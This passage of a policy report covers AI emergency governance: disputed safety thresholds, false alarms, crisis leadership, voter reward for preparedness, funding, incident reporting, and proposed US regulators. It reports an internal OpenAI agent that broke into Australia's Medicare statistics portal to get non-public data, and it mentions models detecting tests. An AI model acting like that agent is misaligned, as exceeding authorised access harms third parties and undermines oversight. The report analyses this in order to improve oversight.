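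Economists still disagree about how much of this gap AI has caused. That matters less for aid than for most other policies, because a 23-year-old without a job needs an income whether the cause is AI, remote work or a weak economy. The cause matters more when governments decide what kind of help to offer, since retraining people to leave an occupation makes sense only if the jobs aren't coming back.

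### A disputed threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company observes or expects such acceleration. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

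Five days earlier, the evaluator METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It cautiously attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

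Evidence of either observed or expected progress is enough under the policy, so the disagreement does not change whether the threshold applies, though it could change the date from which it should have applied. A company can cross a threshold for observed progress months before anyone analyses the data, but it crosses one for expected progress when its managers accept a forecast. The two sides may also have meant different kinds of progress, since faster improvement on well-specified tasks need not mean equally fast progress overall. Outsiders can't resolve this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up.

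The choice of measure alone can determine whether a trigger has been met. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners rethink their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Chan and colleagues report two figures from Anthropic. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic is far past 50% by the first measure but only about halfway there by the second.

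Uncertain thresholds can also undermine cooperation between people who want the same outcome. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which players had to invest together to prevent a catastrophe. When they didn't know where the threshold was, or how bad the consequences would be, their investment collapsed.

A government can prevent some of these disputes by specifying the measure, the baseline period, who decides and by what date. It should also say what happens if the company and the evaluator disagree. For example, cheap precautions could begin as soon as either of them reports that the threshold has been met, while an independent panel decides on the expensive ones within a month. If a trigger depends on expectations, the company should publish its forecast with numbers and dates so that others can check it later. Governments should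 keep using some forecasts, because a defence that takes a long time to build may have to start before there is anything to observe.

### False alarms and ignored triggers

In the invented example, about seven in ten alarms are false (180 of 260). The ministry is still right to act on them, but the first three alarms have a one-in-three chance of all being false. A minister who has spent £600 million on unneeded preparations may well ignore the fourth. Mengesha notes that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standards.

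The ministry should say at the start how many false alarms it expects. It could also wait for a second indicator before spending the £200 million. If the second indicator is as accurate as the first and independent of it, the chance of the hazard is 64% when both give an alarm. Waiting would raise the average gain from £28 million to £44 million a year, but the ministry would miss 36% of true cases instead of 20%. A second indicator that uses the same data would add much less. The first alarm could still trigger low-cost steps, such as checking the contact list for cloud companies and putting specialist staff on call.

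The opposite failure is that a trigger works correctly but nobody acts on it. Acting may be expensive or upset a powerful industry. Mengesha explains that companies resist precise triggers because these limit managers' discretion, which is valuable when competitors are close behind. Exceptions can also weaken a trigger. Anthropic has proposed that a developer could lower its required safeguards if a competitor passes the same capability threshold without those safeguards. This would keep careful companies from bearing the cost alone, but one careless company could then loosen the rules for everyone.

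Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating which observation would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had committed. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies could also post bonds and lose the money if they failed to act on a trigger they had declared.

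Mengesha calls the proposal tentative. The bonds would have to be large. If ignoring a trigger were worth $500 million to a company, and the authority had a 50% chance of proving the breach, the bond would have to be more than $1 billion to make ignoring the trigger unprofitable. Someone other than the company would also have to decide whether the trigger had been met, because the company would have a financial incentive to deny it.

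Bonds would do little to discipline a government, because the money would only move from one public account to another. A legislature could instead make action the default. Aid for workers, for example, could start when the trigger is met unless a minister stops it and publishes the reason. Automatic action would be too risky for data centre shutdowns, because a false alarm could cut off hospitals and businesses. For measures like that, the trigger should require ministers to decide by a fixed deadline and explain their decision publicly, but leave them free to decide against a shutdown.

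## Who decides, who pays and who checks

A rule that makes ministers decide by a fixed deadline works only if everyone knows which minister must decide. Governments have not settled which minister that is for many AI emergencies.

### Who is in charge

If an AI agent disabled the payment system that hospitals use to buy medicines, the health department, the finance ministry and the cybersecurity agency would each have a reason to take charge, but each could also reasonably expect another to do it. In Britain, the department that handles a subject day to day also leads the response to emergencies in it, which works well when the subject is obvious.

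Two bodies at the centre of the British government could settle such disputes. One is the COBR Directorate, named after the committee that coordinates the national response to a crisis. The Cabinet Office formed it in 2025 by merging its long-term resilience team with its crisis response unit, so the people who write plans now work alongside those who use them. But the Cabinet Office says that lead departments remain responsible for planning, response and recovery, and that the directorate coordinates them where needed.

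The other body is the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, announced in July 2026. Its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The taskforce itself reports to the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant, and to Narayan, the AI minister, who leads it. The government also moved the AI Security Institute into the same central office, which should help the institute's warnings reach the prime minister more directly. In an emergency, though, the two reporting lines could leave officials unsure whose instructions to follow.

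The taskforce's remit is a bigger problem. The July announcement gives it the job of transforming public services, promoting growth and spreading AI across the public sector. In October, Narayan told Parliament that it was also leading the wider work on resilience to AI's risks. A team with both jobs could make safety a condition of adoption. But it would have a political incentive to favour adoption, which produces results that a prime minister can announce, whereas an attack may go unnoticed if preparation succeeds. The government modelled the taskforce on the Covid-19 Vaccines Taskforce, which had a single urgent aim and a result that everyone could see. To reduce the conflict, the government could guarantee the institute's right to publish warnings without the taskforce's approval.

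Australia assigns responsibility for crises by type of hazard, an approach that can be hard to apply to AI. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The incident was at once a cyberattack, an AI safety failure and a problem for the health system. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the inquiry that followed, the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. Five other public bodies took part, including the cybersecurity coordinator, the signals intelligence agency and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

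Small administrations have fewer bodies to coordinate but also fewer specialists. Estonia has only about 1.4 million people, but its Emergency Act of 2017 still divided the work, making the central bank responsible for keeping payments running and local authorities responsible for water and heating. Officials in a small country are more likely to know one another, but in an emergency several of these bodies might need the same few AI experts at once.

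The Welsh Government saves effort by adapting the UK's classified risk assessment to Welsh conditions. It works with the country's four local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and other responders. Any small administration could adapt a larger partner's analysis if the partner shared it, but it would also inherit the partner's omissions. If the UK assessment had no scenario for loss of control over AI, Wales would have to write its own or plan without one.

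Naming a default leader would be a cheap way to avoid delay. The COBR Directorate, for example, could lead on any suspected AI emergency for the first 24 hours and then hand over to a named department. As Hargreaves warns about separate resilience bodies, departments might stop treating the problem as their own, but a short time limit would reduce that risk.

### Voters reward relief more than preparedness

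A government pays for preparedness now, but the benefit may never be visible. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward such a government anyway. They matched the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties with disaster damage and federal spending in each county over the three years before each election.

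Relief spending included payments to farmers who had lost crops and help with clearing debris. Preparedness included flood control, training for firefighters and planning for earthquakes. Healy and Malhotra estimated a model of this form:

vote share = *a* × damage + *b* × relief + *c* × preparedness + *d* × previous vote share + county effect + year effect

The vote share is the share won by the party holding the presidency. The county effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes national swings, so the estimates depend on how spending changed within a county from one election to the next. Healy and Malhotra measured spending as the logarithm of one plus dollars per person, so an extra dollar counts for more in a county that has received little.

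| | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Average federal spending per year, 1985–2004 | $3.05 billion | $195 million |
| Change in vote share if spending rises from $1 to $10 per person | +0.77 percentage points | −0.23 points, not statistically significant |
| Effect on later disaster damage | None detected | About $7 less per dollar spent, within one election cycle |

On these figures, about $27,000 of relief won the president's party one extra vote. The estimate for preparedness is precise enough to rule out an electoral reward as large as the one for relief. Yet preparedness did far more to prevent damage. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it is worth about $15 over all future years, assuming 4% interest and that preparedness loses 6% of its effect each year.

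The exact return is much less certain than the voting result. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the $7 figure. The $7 is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list might do less good.

Healy and Malhotra also examined why voters did not reward preparedness spending. Confusion over which president deserved the credit probably wasn't the main cause, because voters did not reward even projects that started and finished within one presidential term. They responded no better to larger projects than to small ones. Their response did depend on who received the money. They rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but showed no response to relief spent on shared needs such as debris removal, and most preparedness spending also goes on shared needs.

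A government might conclude that it should pay for preparedness through direct grants, such as vouchers that small firms could spend on backups. The study can't show whether this would win votes, because so little preparedness money went to individuals that the estimate is compatible with either a large reward or a large penalty from voters. Direct grants could also draw money away from better measures, such as screening synthetic DNA orders, that don't give anyone a payment to be grateful for.

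Better information might reduce opposition to preparedness spending. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) summarises a study in which opposition came from a lack of information, or from misconceptions about how preparedness compares with relief. Experience of disasters did not explain the opposition. Ministers could therefore publish estimates of what a measure would save, although people who tell a researcher that they support preparedness may not change their vote because of it.

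Counties received about 1.8% more relief for every extra percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party at the previous election. This is another argument for setting the rules for AI-related aid before ministers know which towns will need it.

### Protecting the money

If voters don't reward preparedness, a finance minister will be tempted to cut its funding whenever money is short. Governments can make such cuts harder in several ways, but each involves a trade-off.

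| Arrangement | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year fund | Staff and projects that need several years | Freedom to change course as AI changes |
| Contingency reserve | The ability to pay for a response within days | Protection that the same money could have bought in advance |
| Ring-fencing | Preparedness money from other uses | The chance to move money to something more valuable |

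A multi-year fund suits work such as replacing old hospital equipment, which can't stop and restart with every budget. British digital services have suffered from a lack of suitable funding. Re:State's *The Scaling State*, published in October 2026, cites a government review in which only one in five survey respondents thought the funding model allowed effective investment in digital services and their running costs. Britain already uses multi-year funding for some resilience work. A fund for civil society groups, worth up to £2.5 million, or about £1 million a year, runs from October 2026 to March 2029.

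A department with a five-year plan for AI could end up paying for the wrong tools, because models may be out of date within months. It could instead commit to defenders' salaries and maintenance for five years but choose its software every year.

With a contingency reserve, a government doesn't have to guess which emergency will come, but money can't provide a trained team overnight. If isolating vulnerable hospital equipment takes 18 months, a reserve released on the day of an attack won't protect it. The reserve would be more useful for overtime, emergency contractors and temporary laboratories, particularly if officials had agreed on prices beforehand. The finance ministry also needs a rule for releasing the money, or it may spend the first week of a crisis negotiating.

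Ring-fencing stops a department from using its cyber budget to cover a shortfall in routine care, but it also prevents sensible changes. If officials set aside £50 million for DNA screening and a good scheme costs only £20 million, the remaining £30 million might do more good in disease surveillance. A ring-fence around preparedness as a whole would allow that transfer, but would leave departments more room to relabel ordinary spending as preparedness. A later government determined to cancel any of these arrangements could still do so.

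AI developers could pay for part of the work of building resilience. A levy on the largest companies would raise money before any harm occurred, but it would be hard to collect from foreign developers whose models anyone can download. Liability would make the responsible company pay for damage, but only if investigators could trace the harm to it and it could afford the compensation. Under either approach, governments would still need public money to protect hospitals from attackers nobody can identify.

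### What companies know before governments do

The Medicare breach shows how slowly information about an AI incident can reach a government. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

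Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages. The dates below are in Australian time.

| Period | Days | Cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI had not yet documented the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI had documented it but not told Australia |
| 10 to about 19 September | 9 | The warning had not reached the prime minister's office |

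OpenAI documented the breach after searching "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It had begun reviewing earlier activity because of the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). OpenAI says it had planned to finish investigating before sending agencies the details, and admits it should have told them earlier what it had found so far.

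Its warning then went to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the signals intelligence agency that day, but did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. The cybersecurity coordinator, the AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office did not hear about the incident for nine days.

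A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened this delay only partly. If OpenAI had been obliged to report within three days of documenting the breach, Australia would have known 26 days sooner. But in the 54 days before that, OpenAI had failed to detect the breach. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the Hugging Face investigation who said that OpenAI also noticed that intrusion only well after others had contained it. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could even give companies a reason not to look for incidents. Governments would need to combine the deadline with a duty to monitor agents, and give companies an emergency contact who answers at night.

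Australia has started on some of this. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 of the inquiry's recommendations. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which is weaker than a commitment to require reports. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government is also weighing a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents and plans a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties". Legislation could follow in 2027.

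Narayan said the British government was considering how companies could identify and report near-misses under its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He also said officials had spent several weeks working with AI companies and the American government to keep the AI Security Institute's pre-release access to models. The institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among others, at the time. Access that depends on goodwill is useful, but a company could withdraw it if the results became embarrassing.

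Tests before release might not have caught the Medicare breach, because the agent was internal. Evaluators who work inside a company are more likely to catch such a breach. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, a non-profit evaluator, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

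OpenAI followed with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed that these limits have already mattered. The risk of helping competitors is a fair reason to withhold evidence from the public, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a government official bound to secrecy. Governments could require companies to send them the unredacted version. The official who received it would need enough technical knowledge to use it and secure systems to store it, since a leak would help competitors and hostile states.

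### What a regulator could measure and order

Members of the US Congress put forward three major proposals in late 2026 that would turn some of these voluntary arrangements into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals have not become law, and they would not override stronger state laws.

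| Proposal | What the regulator could measure | What it could order | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | Models, through evaluations | A block on a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Models, through evaluations | The same, and developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Approval comes at release, after companies may have used a model internally |
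| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Models, and work inside companies through government evaluators | The same block, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

To block a model, a regulator needs a convincing measurement of its danger. Without binding standards, a regulator under the FRONTIER Act might have to argue each case from scratch against a company with more staff and better data. The regulator would be free to respond to new dangers, but companies would find it harder to know in advance what they had to do.

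If release requires approval, by contrast, the company has to wait for the regulator's decision. This is the clearest of the three powers and probably the slowest to exercise. The regulator would also be under pressure to approve a useful model, and its evidence would come from tests that the model might detect. An approval rule would do little about an agent like the one in the Medicare case if the company never meant to release it.

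The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with that case. Government evaluators inside the company might have seen the agent's activity, and the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. An Australian agency would benefit only if the law covered harm abroad. The delay is a serious weakness because the length of tasks that agents can complete will grow about sixfold in 18 months if it keeps doubling every seven months.

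All three proposals put the regulator in a department whose main work is promoting American business, so it could face the same conflict as Britain's AI Taskforce. An independent agency would be further removed from that work but would take longer to set up. Wherever Congress puts the regulator, it would achieve little by blocking a model that people had already downloaded.

### Whose harm counts

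What regulators and planners choose to measure affects who gets protection. For example, one AI failure might cut 100,000 office workers off from their email for a day, while another disables remote monitoring for 2,000 seriously ill people for a week. The first causes 100,000 person-days of disruption and the second 14,000. An official who relied on that measure would protect the email system first, although the second failure is much more likely to kill someone.

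In *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024) criticise the lists of social harms that researchers use to evaluate AI systems. They argue that harm depends on where and how people use a system, that social power shapes harms, and that different harms have no common unit of measurement. An evaluation based on a general list therefore provides limited information about what a system will do in a particular community. They propose putting governance first instead of relying on such evaluations.

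The same criticism applies to national indicators, including those that Gandhi and colleagues proposed. But a finance ministry has one budget, and any way of dividing it implies a judgement about which harms matter more. Refusing to compare harms would only hide that judgement. The criticism is a better reason to publish the choice and let the people affected contest it than to avoid comparison.

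Those people also know things that officials don't. A patient who uses remote monitoring can explain what happens in the first hour without it, while a national database may record only that the service was unavailable. The Cabinet Office has developed a Risk Vulnerability Tool that estimates how many people would suffer disproportionately from selected emergencies, and an expert group on vulnerable people has reviewed it. Using the tool is better than treating everyone as equally vulnerable, though the experts may still have different priorities from vulnerable people themselves.

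Participation takes time. In July 2025 the British government began consulting on whether emergency responders should have a stronger legal duty to work with voluntary, community and faith groups. Five months later, in December, it had made no final decision but promised more analysis and said it would consider alternatives to a new legal duty. A process that long would take up most of the six or seven months before open-weight models catch up with a new cyber capability.

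A government can save time by consulting on priorities before it needs them. Every few years, a panel of citizens could decide which services must be restored first and which groups need extra help. Officials could then act quickly within those priorities and explain their decisions afterwards. The panel should include people chosen at random and pay them for their time, because open meetings tend to attract organised groups and companies that can afford to send someone. The panel's decisions would still become outdated, so officials should reopen them if AI begins to harm people the panel did not consider.

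### Who checks the work

Parliaments can obtain information that a government would rather not publish. The public knows about the nine-day delay in Canberra because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents, and the minister for government services released almost 100 pages in November. By 10 November the government had published the inquiry's recommendations but not its findings, though it has since released the full review. Legislators can ask good questions after an incident, but they find it harder to know what to ask about a plan they have never seen.

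Auditors have more time and better access. Australia's national auditor, the ANAO, has examined how Services Australia manages the privacy of the information it holds on about 27.5 million people. Auditing privacy procedures doesn't test whether an AI agent can break into a website, so auditors may need to hire security specialists as well as accountants. Audits also tend to describe how things stood months earlier, which is a bigger problem for software than for flood walls.

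Britain's Cabinet Office has committed to having independent panels of technical experts examine the government's preparations for the most damaging emergencies, those that affect the whole country at once. It ran a pilot in December 2025. The panels could ask questions that legislators don't know to ask, but the Cabinet Office convenes them and also has a leading role in handling those emergencies. They would be more independent if Parliament or the National Audit Office chose the members and received their reports directly.

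Published progress reports let everyone else follow the work. The Cabinet Office's 2026 report on its resilience plan lists dozens of actions, including crisis management training for more than 4,500 civil servants since 2023. Most entries describe things the government has published, launched or started, so a reader can learn that officials attended a course but not whether they now respond faster. The planned Cyber Resilience Index for critical infrastructure could supply some of the missing results, if its designers protect it against gaming and the government publishes enough of it.

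Governments have plenty of outside advice, including the Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (December 2026). Re:State's 20 ideas for reforming the state include an annual Technology Statement and an independent Office for Technology Assessment. The office could help MPs judge technical claims that they now have to take from ministers or companies. It would compete with the AI Security Institute for the same few experts, so it would probably need to borrow staff and publish those staff members' links to the bodies they assess.

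A useful progress report would give a target, the starting point, the latest result and the name of the official responsible. For hospitals, it might include the number that could restore patient records within three days last year, the number that can now, and who has to explain the difference. Attackers could exploit a list of the hospitals that failed, so the government should publish only the total and give the names to a small committee of legislators bound to secrecy. The committee could then summon the responsible minister if the same hospitals failed again.
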